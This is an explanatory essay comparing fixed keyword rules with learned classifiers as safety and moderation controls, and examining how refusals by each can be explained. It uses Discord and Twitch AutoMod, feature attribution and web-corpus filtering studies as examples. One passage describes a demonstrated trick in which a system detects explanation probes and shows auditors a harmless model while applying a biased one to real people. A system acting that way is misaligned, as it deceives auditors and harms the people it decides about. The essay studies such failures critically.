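# Explainable refusals and the choice between rule-based and learned safety controls

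## Refusals, reasons and two kinds of safety control

An explainable refusal is a decision to deny someone something, given with reasons that people can understand. Banks, online platforms, public authorities and companies that run AI models regularly refuse people things, often using software, and laws, courts and auditors often require them to give reasons. The software may apply a rule written in advance, such as a list of forbidden words, or use a model trained on examples to recognise cases that look harmful. Written rules are easy to explain but often easy to get round, while learned models can catch more but are hard to explain. This raises a worry in AI policy that a duty to give reasons may push organisations towards the control they can defend most easily and away from the one that protects people best.

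### One blocked message, two answers

Discord, a chat service on which communities run their own moderated spaces, offers both kinds of control. Its AutoMod tool checks a message before anyone else sees it. In a keyword rule, moderators list up to 1,000 unwanted terms, and an asterisk lets a term match longer words. One of Discord's examples is "cat*", which catches the phrase "get a cat-sitter". Suppose a community has that rule and a member asks whether anyone can recommend a cat-sitter. AutoMod blocks the message and shows the member a notice that nobody else can see. The member then writes to the moderators to ask why.

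The moderators can say exactly why the message was blocked. According to the developer reference discord-api-types, the record of such a block contains both the term the moderators configured and the text that matched it. So they can reply that the message contained "cat-sitter" and that their list blocks words beginning with "cat". Nothing else affected the decision, and the member can check this by deleting the word and posting again. The explanation is true and complete, but it doesn't show that the rule was sensible, and in this case the block was a mistake.

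Suppose the same member posts an advertisement for a pet shop, and AutoMod's spam filter blocks it. The filter uses machine learning, drawing on messages that users have reported as spam, to flag what Discord calls "messages with similar qualities". The moderators can tell the member that the advertisement resembled messages other users had reported. But Discord's description gives them no way to explain which qualities mattered, how much each one counted, or what to change.

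An honest reason for a word-list block can also show users how to evade the list. Discord supplies ready-made lists of slurs, sexual terms and severe profanity, and it keeps their contents secret so that people with bad intentions cannot easily work around them. In the forum post *[SUGGESTION] AutoMod blocking reason in system message*, a user who runs a Discord community reported constant questions from members about blocked messages and proposed showing them the phrase that matched, but conceded that this might help them find workarounds. A fixed list makes a full explanation easy to give, but the people running it may not want to give one.

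### The terms

The member in both versions of the story received a *refusal*, a decision that denies a person something they asked for or takes it away. A declined loan, a removed post, a stopped payment and a blocked request to an AI model are all refusals. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system and is accountable for the system's decisions. Here the deployer is the community, whose moderators switched on the filter but did not build it and cannot look inside it. Financial firms are often in the same position. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, cites a British survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

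A *fixed rule* is a condition that people write in advance and that always gives the same result for the same input. The keyword list is a fixed rule, and so is Discord's limit on how many people a single message may mention, which moderators can set as high as 50. A *learned classifier* is a model trained on examples to sort cases, and nobody can read its reasoning directly. It typically produces a score, and somebody must choose a *threshold*, the score at which refusal begins. The mention limit and a spam threshold are both numbers, but a member can count the mentions in a message and has no similar way to work out its spam score.

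A safety control can wrongly refuse a harmless case, like the request for a cat-sitter (a *false positive*), or wrongly let a harmful one through (a *false negative*). Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but refuses more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, advises developers to expect both errors from safety classifiers and to tune the threshold so that the filter doesn't over-block. Fixed rules make both errors too. A member who types "c4t" gets past the list, and *Aetheria* (2025), a paper on content safety systems, calls keyword methods brittle against this sort of respelling, meaning that their performance drops sharply when people adapt to them.

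Deployers have a third option besides readable rules and opaque models, though much of the policy debate overlooks it. An *interpretable model* learns from data yet stays simple enough for a person to follow in full, such as a short scorecard. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American criminal justice. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release, takes in more than 130 factors. A model of three if-then rules predicts rearrest equally well using only age and the number of past crimes. An algorithm learned these rules from data, though they look handwritten.

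Whether the third option is practical depends on the type of data. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age or income. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) consider interpretable models for text and images admirable but hard to build. A bank that scores loan applications can therefore reasonably look for an interpretable model, but a chat service that screens free text for harassment may not find one that performs well enough.

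### Who is asking

People who ask for an explanation of the same refusal may want different things. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) even calls an explanation made for one role useless to people in another.

Somebody who has just lost a loan or a post mostly wants to know what to change, or whether the decision is worth disputing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest giving them statements such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". A court has to settle whether the decision was lawful and who is responsible for it, so it needs to know which rule the deployer applied and whether the deployer applied that rule to this person. An auditor or supervisor cares less about any single refusal. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes this audience as wanting rigorous documentation that the system meets legal and business standards. *Meaningful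 XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, groups judges, regulators and auditors together, but its description of their work covers two different jobs, evaluating how a system performs and deciding whether a particular output was appropriate and legal.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that decision-makers who work with the system also need explanations for their own purposes, apart from anything they owe to the people they decide about. A moderator deciding whether to lift a block is one example.

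Because of these differences, a fixed rule gives a deployer a large advantage when an individual asks for reasons, but a smaller one when a supervisor asks for evidence of performance. The log entry that names "cat*" and "cat-sitter" satisfies the member and gives a court much of what it would need. It is of little use to an auditor, because it doesn't show how many harmless messages the list has stopped this year or how many abusive ones it has missed. To find out, the auditor has to run the filter on a sample of messages whose proper treatment is already known, and that test works just as well on a learned classifier.

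### The argument in five premises

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Robbins (2019) argues that when a decision needs an explanation, as declining a loan does, deployers should use old-fashioned automation with hard-coded considerations instead of machine learning. Robbins reasons that an explanation is useful only to somebody who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. For example, a low ratio of debt to savings is a fair ground for lending, but an applicant's height is not. Anyone who can list the acceptable considerations could program them directly, which would make machine learning unnecessary.

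The last step is too quick, because a list of acceptable considerations is not yet a rule. A lender may know that debt and income matter and height does not, but still not know how much debt is too much at a given income. An interpretable model can learn this from past loans and show what it learned. Robbins's reasoning supports controlling what goes into a decision, but it does not establish that the whole decision should be written by hand. Robbins also recognizes that requiring explanations everywhere could force designers to use weaker systems. When a bank's fraud detector locks a card until the customer confirms a purchase, what matters is how well it detects fraud.

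Robbins writes about what deployers ought to do. The worry in AI policy concerns what they actually do under pressure from law and audit, and it rests on a chain of five premises:

1. Laws, courts or auditors demand reasons for refusals.
2. A fixed rule supplies those reasons more cheaply than a learned classifier.
3. The fixed rule protects people less well.
4. Deployers therefore choose the fixed rule.
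5. People end up worse protected.

From here on, *substitution* means the deployer's choice in premise 4 to use a fixed rule instead of a learned classifier because the rule is easier to explain. Without that reason, the premise would be only the claim that many organisations use fixed rules, which nobody doubts.

Any step in this chain can fail. The law may accept a thin reason, such as "resembles reported spam", which a classifier's deployer can give at almost no cost. Secrecy can remove the rule's cost advantage, as it partly does at Discord. Rudin disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least on structured data, but that finding concerns models that learned their rules from data and offers little support for a hand-written word list.

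Even if the first four premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion in the fifth. A deployer can keep a word list for a narrow job and run a classifier behind it, as any Discord community can today. A weak filter exposes members to more spam, but it may also silence fewer of them by mistake, and a member who learns the true reason for a block can contest it. Anyone who claims that people are worse off has to count those who are wrongly refused as well as those exposed to harmful cases.

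### Testing the argument field by field

Credit, content moderation, banking and AI models differ enough that the argument could hold in one and fail in the next. Three questions decide it in each:

- Does the demand for reasons require a fixed rule, or merely favour one?
- Is the fixed rule the weaker control in that field?
- Is there evidence that deployers switched to it for that reason?

International guidance for insurance supervisors, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, suggests that insurers could consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model have limits. This wording favours simpler models but does not require them, so insurers could still use complex models with added safeguards. A "simpler model" may well be an interpretable one that learned from data.

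A demand for clear rules is also different from a demand for fixed rules in the sense used here, though the two are easily confused. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on labelling content with a small language model, notes that large platforms write their policies as black-and-white codes so that different reviewers reach the same result, and then have both human reviewers and machine learning models apply them. A learned classifier can therefore enforce a norm as exact as a tax code, and a law that requires published, precise standards does not by itself ban such classifiers.

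Finding out whether the rule is weaker requires measurement, and the result will depend on the task and on how hard people try to get around the control.

Evidence of switching is the hardest to find. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call poor explainability an obstacle to the adoption of AI in finance, which fits the argument, but hesitating to adopt a model is different from replacing one, and hesitation leaves few records. There is at least a sign that the motive exists among individuals. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build filters for YouTube comments by writing keyword rules, by labelling examples, and by instructing a large language model in plain words. The language model caught more unwanted comments at similar precision, and one participant who acknowledged this still chose rules, saying "I just like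 the transparency of rules more."

This is one remark from a small study of undergraduates who were filtering content for themselves, and the group as a whole had no clear favourite among the methods. Wang and colleagues do expect transparency to matter more to community moderators, who have to account for their decisions to others. Premise 4 relies on the same mechanism, but here it is only a prediction and involves no legal duty.

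Fixed rules are also used for many other reasons, each of which produces the same visible outcome as substitution. Wang and colleagues point to the expense of running a language model over the roughly 500 million messages that Twitter's users sent each day. *Aetheria* attributes the wide adoption of keyword lists to their simplicity and speed, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* lists delay, memory use and upkeep among the burdens that classifiers bring. Old systems persist because replacing them takes money and staff time, so a word list from a decade ago will keep running until somebody has a reason to remove it. Lack of data is another reason. Discord's custom keyword rules work in any language, whereas its spam filter works only in English. Discord does not explain the difference, but a filter that learns from user reports needs reports in each language, while a moderator can add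 a Finnish swear word to a keyword list without any.

A list of rules suits some tasks. Participants in the YouTube experiment found rules easiest when they wanted to avoid a particular subject, such as news of a bombing that had affected them personally.

The number of fixed rules in a field is therefore weak evidence of why deployers chose them. A deployer's own explanation of the choice would be better evidence, as would a switch to a different type of control soon after a new duty to give reasons took effect. Better still would be a firm that used fixed rules where it had to give reasons and learned classifiers for similar work where it did not.

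## What counts as an explanation, and which kinds a learned classifier can give

The second premise is that it is easier to give reasons for a refusal made by a fixed rule than for one made by a learned classifier. How far this is true depends on what the reasons must contain. "Why was I refused?" has at least six possible answers, and the deployer of a classifier can give some of them with almost no effort.

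### Six answers to the same question

Suppose a learned filter blocks an advertisement that contains a link and comes from an account opened two days earlier. The sender asks why.

| Kind of answer | What the sender might hear | Can the deployer of an opaque classifier give it? |
|---|---|---|
| The norm breached | "Your message broke our rule against spam." | Yes, if the classifier learned to detect that category |
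| The main factors | "Mostly the link and the age of your account." | Yes, as an estimate |
| All the factors | A list of everything that affected the decision | Yes, but the list may be too long to use |
| How the factors combined | "We block links from accounts less than a week old." | Only approximately |
| The whole model | The complete filter, in a form a person can follow | No |
| A change that would have altered the result | "Without the link, we would have let it through." | Yes, and running the filter again confirms it |

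Four of these answers (main factors, all factors, their combination and the whole model) come from *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020), which sorts European legal texts by what each one demands. Bibal and colleagues treat the four as increasingly strict requirements and think opaque models can meet the first three, though each is harder to meet than the one before.

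At the most basic level of explanation, EU consumer law requires online marketplaces to state the "main parameters" that determine how they rank offers, and how important each one is. An engineer can estimate a factor's importance in any model by shuffling its values and measuring how much the model's errors increase. If shuffling account ages hardly affects the errors, age matters little. The duty concerns the model in general, so a marketplace doesn't have to repeat the analysis for every decision. The method is less useful for images, because the importance of a single pixel means little to anybody.

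The next level requires a list of every factor. Belgian law, for example, obliges insurers to tell customers the criteria they used to set a premium. A complete list lets people check that a forbidden factor such as race is absent. Bibal and colleagues think an opaque model can yield such a list, but the list may have thousands of entries. A linear model, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results, has the same problem when it uses thousands of factors, even though its formula is transparent. A rulebook that people have extended for twenty years can also become too long for its readers to follow.

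At the third level, the deployer must show how the factors combined in a particular decision. Bibal and colleagues find this requirement in official guidance on EU data protection law, which refers to "the rationale behind" a decision. They suggest using an interpretable model or applying a post-hoc method to an opaque one, but they say the post-hoc method gives only "clues".

Only a demand for the whole model rules out opaque models. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, a short companion paper, that only interpretable models can then be used, because nobody could understand a neural network even after receiving all of it. Their example, an EU law under which supervisors may ask investment firms about their trading algorithms, supports this only weakly. The passage they quote mentions strategies, limits, risk controls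 and tests, and a firm could document all of those for an opaque model.

None of the four levels requires a rule written by hand. A scorecard learned from data would satisfy even the strictest one.

Public authorities must explain their decisions more fully than private firms. They must state the factual and legal grounds of a decision, and Belgian law adds that the statement must reflect the real motives. According to Bibal and colleagues, however, an authority that applies objective conditions only has to explain whether the person met them. A university awarding a degree can point out that the student has passed every course. An authority choosing among job applicants has discretion and must give more precise reasons. This directly supports the second premise, since an authority that turns a judgement into a checklist also shortens the explanation it must give.

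### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Most explanations that deployers can attach to an opaque classifier's individual decisions come from two techniques. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, and counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

The first technique uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate them with a 20-dollar taxi ride shared by Alice and Bob. Alice has the better passenger rating. If she orders the car, it costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders it, it costs 15 dollars, and adding Alice costs another 5. Alice therefore adds 10 dollars when she orders and 5 when Bob does, an average of 7.50. Bob adds 15 dollars when he orders and 10 when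 Alice does, an average of 12.50. These averages are their shares of the fare, and they add up to the full 20 dollars.

To explain a refusal, an analyst treats the factors as the players and the classifier's output as the fare, and measures each factor's effect against a reference case called the baseline. Suppose the filter from the example blocks a message only when it both contains a link (A) and comes from a new account (B). The output is 1 for "blocked" and 0 for "allowed", and the baseline is a message with neither feature.

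- Add the link first, and the output stays at 0. Add the new account, and it rises to 1. In this order A contributes 0 and B contributes 1.
- Add the new account first, and the output stays at 0. Add the link, and it rises to 1. In this order B contributes 0 and A contributes 1.

Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.5.

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies the smallest change to a refused case that would have produced a different result. The analyst looks for it by altering the case's features and running the classifier again. Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many days of account age count as much as one link. In this case, removing the link would have let the message through, and so would sending it from an older account.

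Both accounts are correct, but they are useful for different things. A sender who hears that the link was responsible for half of the refusal may think that deleting it gets the message only halfway to acceptance, when deleting it is enough. A different filter might block a message if *either* feature is present. Whichever feature comes first raises the output to 1, and the second adds nothing, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5. But deleting the link now achieves nothing, because the new account still triggers the block. The sender can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether deleting the link would work, so a list of weighted factors cannot replace an account of how the factors combined.

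The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. An analyst who compares the message with an ordinary message that contains a link and comes from an old account will attribute the first filter's refusal entirely to the new account and give the link a value of zero. Neither baseline is wrong, so a deployer can pick the one that yields the more comfortable reason.

Counterfactuals are easier to trust in one respect, because they correctly identify a minimal change that alters the output, though Buijsman (2023) notes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that they leave the model opaque. They can still mislead by what they omit. A lender whose model illegally marks down applicants of one ethnic group could truthfully tell a member of that group that a 10% higher income would have secured the loan, without revealing the discrimination. Robbins adds that when a model has many inputs, many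 of them may have to change together to alter the result, and a list of forty changes is hardly a useful explanation.

The counterfactual explanation is also the one a spammer would most want. A classifier's deployer is no better able to avoid this problem than someone using a secret word list.

### When the explanation does not match the model

A post-hoc explanation can be convincing and wrong. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses a distinction from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is *plausible* if it looks reasonable to a reader, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its result. Researchers can test an explanation of a text classifier for faithfulness by masking the words it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. They also check whether those words alone reproduce the prediction.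 Both checks are necessary because, in a case like the either-or filter, masking only the link changes nothing, even though the link alone would have been enough for a block.

LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for producing such explanations. LIME makes altered copies of the case, runs the classifier on each one and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The weights in that linear model are the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. LIME would therefore report different weights to each refused applicant, and no single set describes the classifier as a whole.

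SHAP estimates Shapley values. Computing them exactly requires the model's output for every combination of factors. Thirty factors have more than a billion combinations, so in practice the general-purpose version of SHAP uses a sample of them.

Researchers can measure how close these estimates come only if they already know the model's true reasons. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such a test on an interpretable model for heart disease screening. The researchers read off the exact importance of each factor, then ran SHAP and LIME on the model as if it were opaque. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of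 the number of samples, which means it put roughly four out of five pairs of factors in the right order. Its top ten factors included about six of the true top ten.

These figures are for importance across the whole model, but a person refused a service wants to know about one decision. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) comes closer, because it averages results over individual test cases. On a dataset of Californian house prices, explanations from both SHAP and LIME failed its faithfulness test in 6% of cases. On a dataset of wine quality, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. A deployer therefore cannot rely on a good result from another dataset.

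The errors described so far are unintentional, but explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) cites a 2020 demonstration in which Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations. Both methods feed the classifier altered copies of an input. These copies often look unlike real cases, so a dishonest deployer can build a system that detects them and answers them with a harmless model, while using a biased model for real people.

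*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that better engineering cannot close the gap for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, because they have no access to what happens in between. It recommends that auditors inspect the model's weights directly or that deployers use models people can interpret.

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further and denies that anyone can tell whether a post-hoc explanation is right. Robbins compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody else speaks: the model's patterns do not correspond to human concepts, so nobody can compare the translation with the original. But readers can check a translation without knowing the language if it makes predictions. The explanation "the link was decisive" predicts that the filter will pass the message without the link, which readers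 can test. Nobody can verify in this way that an explanation is complete, and a court looking for a hidden forbidden factor needs to know that.

The law may not require explanations to be faithful. Bibal and colleagues suspect that lawyers care less about the mathematics than about a train of thought that makes the decision meaningful to the person affected. They cite a system that writes a court's reasoning in a criminal case from the facts and the charges. The text may read well, but it does not come from the model that decided on the charges, so it fits badly with the Belgian duty to state the real motives. Zerilli takes a middle position in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that an explanation in everyday terms will often be enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided that it tracks how the system behaves.

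A classifier's refusals are harder to explain when the explanation must meet a higher standard. Naming the norm takes almost no work, and producing a counterfactual takes some computing time. Giving a faithful account of how the factors combined takes much more work, because the deployer has to test the explanations on its own data and may find that a fifth of them fail. A fixed rule's log passes the same test automatically, because the condition it records is the one that produced the refusal.

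### Robbins's dilemma and the replies

Robbins's 2019 argument for hard-coded automation poses a dilemma. Either people already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision and can program them directly, or they do not know.

Suppose the explanation for a model's diagnosis is the exact colour of the patient's eyes, and no doctor knows whether that is a good reason. The explanation then cannot justify the diagnosis. It might suggest a hypothesis for medical research, and if the research confirmed it, programmers could add eye colour to an ordinary hand-written system. In neither case does the decision itself need machine learning.

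Babic and colleagues answer the first half with the objection already made about lending, that people may know which factors should count without knowing how much each should count. This objection works best for decisions based on a few measurable quantities.

Buijsman objects more generally that people can often judge reasons without being able to write the rule. Almost everyone can recognise a cat, and can tell whether somebody else recognised it on the right basis, but attempts to define "cat" by exact conditions fail. People can also recognise a good driver without being able to fully describe how that person drives. Similarly, a moderator can check a classifier's reasons by reading a highlighted phrase and seeing that it is a threat, or a joke between friends, and still be unable to write a word list that would catch the next threat. Buijsman's objection seems decisive for text and images.

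In the 2025 paper, Robbins in effect concedes the premise of this objection, stressing that engineers turned to machine learning, first to read handwritten digits, because people could not put the patterns into words. If so, programmers cannot hard-code those patterns either, and being able to judge the reasons for a decision does not mean we could have written the rule. Robbins still recommends avoiding opaque models wherever a decision requires interpretability, but the reason has changed. In 2019, Robbins argued that a lender who already knew the acceptable grounds did not need a learned model. On the later view, giving up the model can mean losing patterns that no hand-written rule would capture.

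The later paper also narrows the range of decisions that need explaining. When a model flags a mole as cancerous, a biopsy shows whether it is right, and the patient gains little from hearing about the mole's edges. But when a lender rejects a loan application, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so people can only examine how the lender decided. Even for loans, Robbins thinks post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, because they cannot rule out that the model used some combination of factors that stands in for race. Herzog (2022) defends the opposite view for medicine in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, arguing that explicable algorithms do strengthen patients' autonomy and fair treatment.

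Another way out of the dilemma is to explain the decision without explaining the model. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) proposes that a person should decide, with an opaque system in a supporting role, and give reasons that do not refer to the system. A fraud analyst might use a classifier to choose which payments to examine and then stop one because the invoice is forged. The forged invoice is a complete and checkable reason, and the deployer can keep using the classifier.

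The arrangement works only if the person makes the decision. Buijsman reviews experiments that cast doubt on whether people do. In one, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9% with the system and 55.5% without it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse and spent less effort with an 85% accurate assistant than with a 75% accurate one, which suggests they relied too much on the more accurate one. If a reviewer merely approves the system's refusal and then writes down a respectable reason, that reason is a post-hoc explanation and may be no more faithful than LIME's. Buijsman therefore advises against using AI in ways that leave people only checking its outputs.

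### An exact explanation may justify nothing

An explanation of a refusal can be true without showing that the refusal was right, and the person refused wants to know both. Babic and colleagues distinguish *motivating reasons*, which moved somebody to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. They point out that an American appeals judge normally examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, without investigating what really went on in the trial judge's mind.

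They illustrate the difference with an imaginary rule for allocating donor organs. The rule is simple and public, and it weighs medically relevant factors properly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule completely, and understanding it makes people stop trusting it. Robbins describes the reverse case, in which a system labels someone a dangerous criminal because of race. That reason is unacceptable even though the person happens to be dangerous.

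Babic and colleagues conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation. They also conclude that a reliable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it, provided there is an acceptable ethical justification for its benefits and harms. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* likewise recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people have reason to want may be impossible to extract. This goes too far for individual cases. A lender with an excellent overall record can still refuse an applicant because a clerk mistyped their income, and the applicant will discover the error only by learning which income the lender used.

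However, the distinction exposes a weakness in fixed rules. Robbins's 2025 paper describes a lending rule as an example of a system that needs no separate explanation. The rule approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, approves anyone who earns more than 3,000 and has no debt, and rejects everyone else. An applicant who earns 4,900 euros and owes 200 is refused and can be given a complete explanation, while an applicant who earns 5,100 and owes 100,000 gets the loan. Robbins calls the rule "clearly problematic", and explaining how it works in more detail would not fix it. To justify the refusal, the lender would need loan data showing that people who fail the rule repay less often.

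## When a fixed rule is weaker than a learned classifier

A lender who follows Robbins's income rule can explain every refusal completely and still turn away the wrong people. The third premise is the more general claim that fixed rules protect people less well than learned classifiers do. If this premise is false, a deployer who substitutes a fixed rule for a classifier because the rule is easy to explain gives up no protection.

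### What makes a control brittle

Fixed rules tend to lose much of their effect when inputs change slightly, because they usually test for a sign of harm, such as a word, and not for the harm itself. A rule that blocks a word misses harmful requests phrased without it and also blocks harmless requests that contain it.

Rewording is the simplest way for harmful text to get past a fixed rule. People can make the same threat in many different words, often without trying to evade anything. Language also changes, so a list that nobody updates misses new insults and keeps blocking words that have become harmless. *HALTT* (2026), a project on how hateful vocabulary changes, uses a language model to filter candidate words, keeping only those that are offensive in present-day usage. People who learn what a rule tests for can also avoid it while doing the same harm.

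A word list misses a new insult until somebody notices it and adds it, whereas a classifier may recognise the insult from the rest of the sentence. Once somebody has noticed the gap, a word list is quicker to fix than most classifiers. A moderator can add the insult in a minute, but changing what OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a learned model that finds personal data in text, looks for requires further training, according to its documentation (OpenAI, 2026).

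Learned classifiers have all three problems too, so the premise is that fixed rules have them to a greater degree. Testing this means comparing how much harm each control catches, how many harmless cases it refuses, and how much its performance drops when people change their wording.

### A message filter in numbers

In this invented example, a chat service receives 100,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. A word list catches 120 of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1,996 of the 99,800 harmless ones, or 2%. A classifier catches 180 and wrongly blocks 998, or 1%.

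Of the 2,116 messages the word list blocks, only 5.7% are harmful. The share for the classifier is 15.3%, so a member whose message it blocks has still probably done nothing wrong. Both shares are low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1. At that ratio, wrongly blocking even 1% of harmless messages produces more wrong blocks than there are harmful messages.

Now suppose half of the harmful senders reword their messages. The list catches 10% of the reworded messages and the classifier catches 80%, while both do as well as before on the rest.

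| | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught before rewording | 120 | 180 |
| Harmful messages caught after rewording | 60 + 10 = 70 | 90 + 80 = 170 |
| Harmless messages wrongly blocked | 1,996 | 998 |
| Correct share of blocks before rewording | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Correct share of blocks after rewording | 3.4% | 14.6% |

The classifier's lead grows from 60 harmful messages to 100. The list still blocks as many innocent people as before but protects other people much less. The service could add the new wordings to the list, but each added term may block more harmless messages, and the senders can reword again.

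These figures assume a good classifier and a mediocre list, so they show how brittleness works without showing that real controls behave this way.

### A word list applied to the web

Developers of language models have used word lists to clean very large sets of training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines one of these, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Its creators took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and discarded every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

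Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this step and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), but 21% of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept, which is expected when a single word can trigger removal.

To see what the list had caught, the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some documents in these other groups may have been hateful, which the list was also supposed to catch, but many were probably false positives.

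The errors affected some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each document. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white speakers. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In small samples of the removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

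Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists for this purpose. They found that the list made many mistakes, but they did not compare it with a learned classifier, which might have made fewer.

### Learned filters can make the same mistakes

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on newer web text. It tests the same word list, a list of slurs, two learned filters for training data and three guardrail models, which are language models that check users' requests to an AI model and its answers. It focuses on sentences that mention people's gender or origin.

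The guardrail models treated some groups much as the word list did. Of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender and 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 21.5% and 38.1% respectively, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 43.6% and 68.3%. Of the flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans, the list flagged 99.3%, Llama Guard 95.9% and Qwen3Guard 98.7%. The two learned filters for training data flagged only 8.1% and 0.4% of these sentences, so learning from examples does not always produce this pattern.

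Two students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove from a training collection. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged. These percentages overstate how often the systems err in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the judgements. Still, the audit gives little evidence that replacing a word list with a guardrail model would end the unequal treatment that Dodge and colleagues found.

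### What classifiers recognise that lists cannot

The case for learned classifiers is stronger when judged by the harm they catch. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test messages covering 29 abilities that a hate-speech detector needs. They chose the abilities by reviewing research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Many of the harmless messages closely resemble hateful ones, so a system cannot pass by reacting to a few words.

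As far as has been disclosed, none of the four systems tested was a plain word list, but the test messages show where such a list would fail. A list of slurs would miss all 140 messages that insult a group by implication, without using a slur. A list of group names would catch them, but would also block all 126 neutral messages, such as one in which somebody mentions living with two members of the group. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 85% of the implied insults and passed 84.1% of the neutral messages.

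Perspective also handled altered spelling better than an exact word match could. It caught 98.6% of open expressions of hatred in normal spelling and between 68.2% and 88.7% of hateful messages in the five tests with altered spelling. The classifiers were brittle, but even two models that the researchers had trained on public collections of tweets caught between 37.6% and 69.9% of the altered messages.

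The classifiers often flagged messages that were not hateful. Perspective passed only 15.6% of messages that quoted hateful statements in order to condemn them, and 3.8% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as one saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. It passed 28.4% of messages in which members of a group used a former slur for themselves. Another commercial system, SiftNinja, caught only 9% of hateful messages. Röttger and colleagues tested these systems in 2020 and early 2021. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a deployer may still be running an older classifier.

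### A learned filter that behaves like a word list

Twitch, a live-streaming service, offers streamers a moderation tool that it says uses machine learning. The tool is also called AutoMod but is unrelated to Discord's. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it on private channels with over 107,000 comments from four research collections. At its strictest setting, the tool flagged 22% of the hateful comments. On the two collections made up of implied hate, it flagged only 6% and 7%.

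The researchers suspected that AutoMod was mostly reacting to slurs. They took 110 offensive messages that it had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the ordinary group names with slurs. AutoMod then flagged every one. They also had a language model write harmless sentences, such as educational ones, using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way.

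AutoMod has a *recall* of 22%, meaning that it catches 22% of harmful cases. At that rate, it would catch 44 of the 200 harmful messages in the invented example, fewer than the word list catches even after the senders reword their messages. The comparison is rough because some of the test comments were written specifically to fool classifiers, but it shows that a deployer cannot assume that learning from examples makes a filter better.

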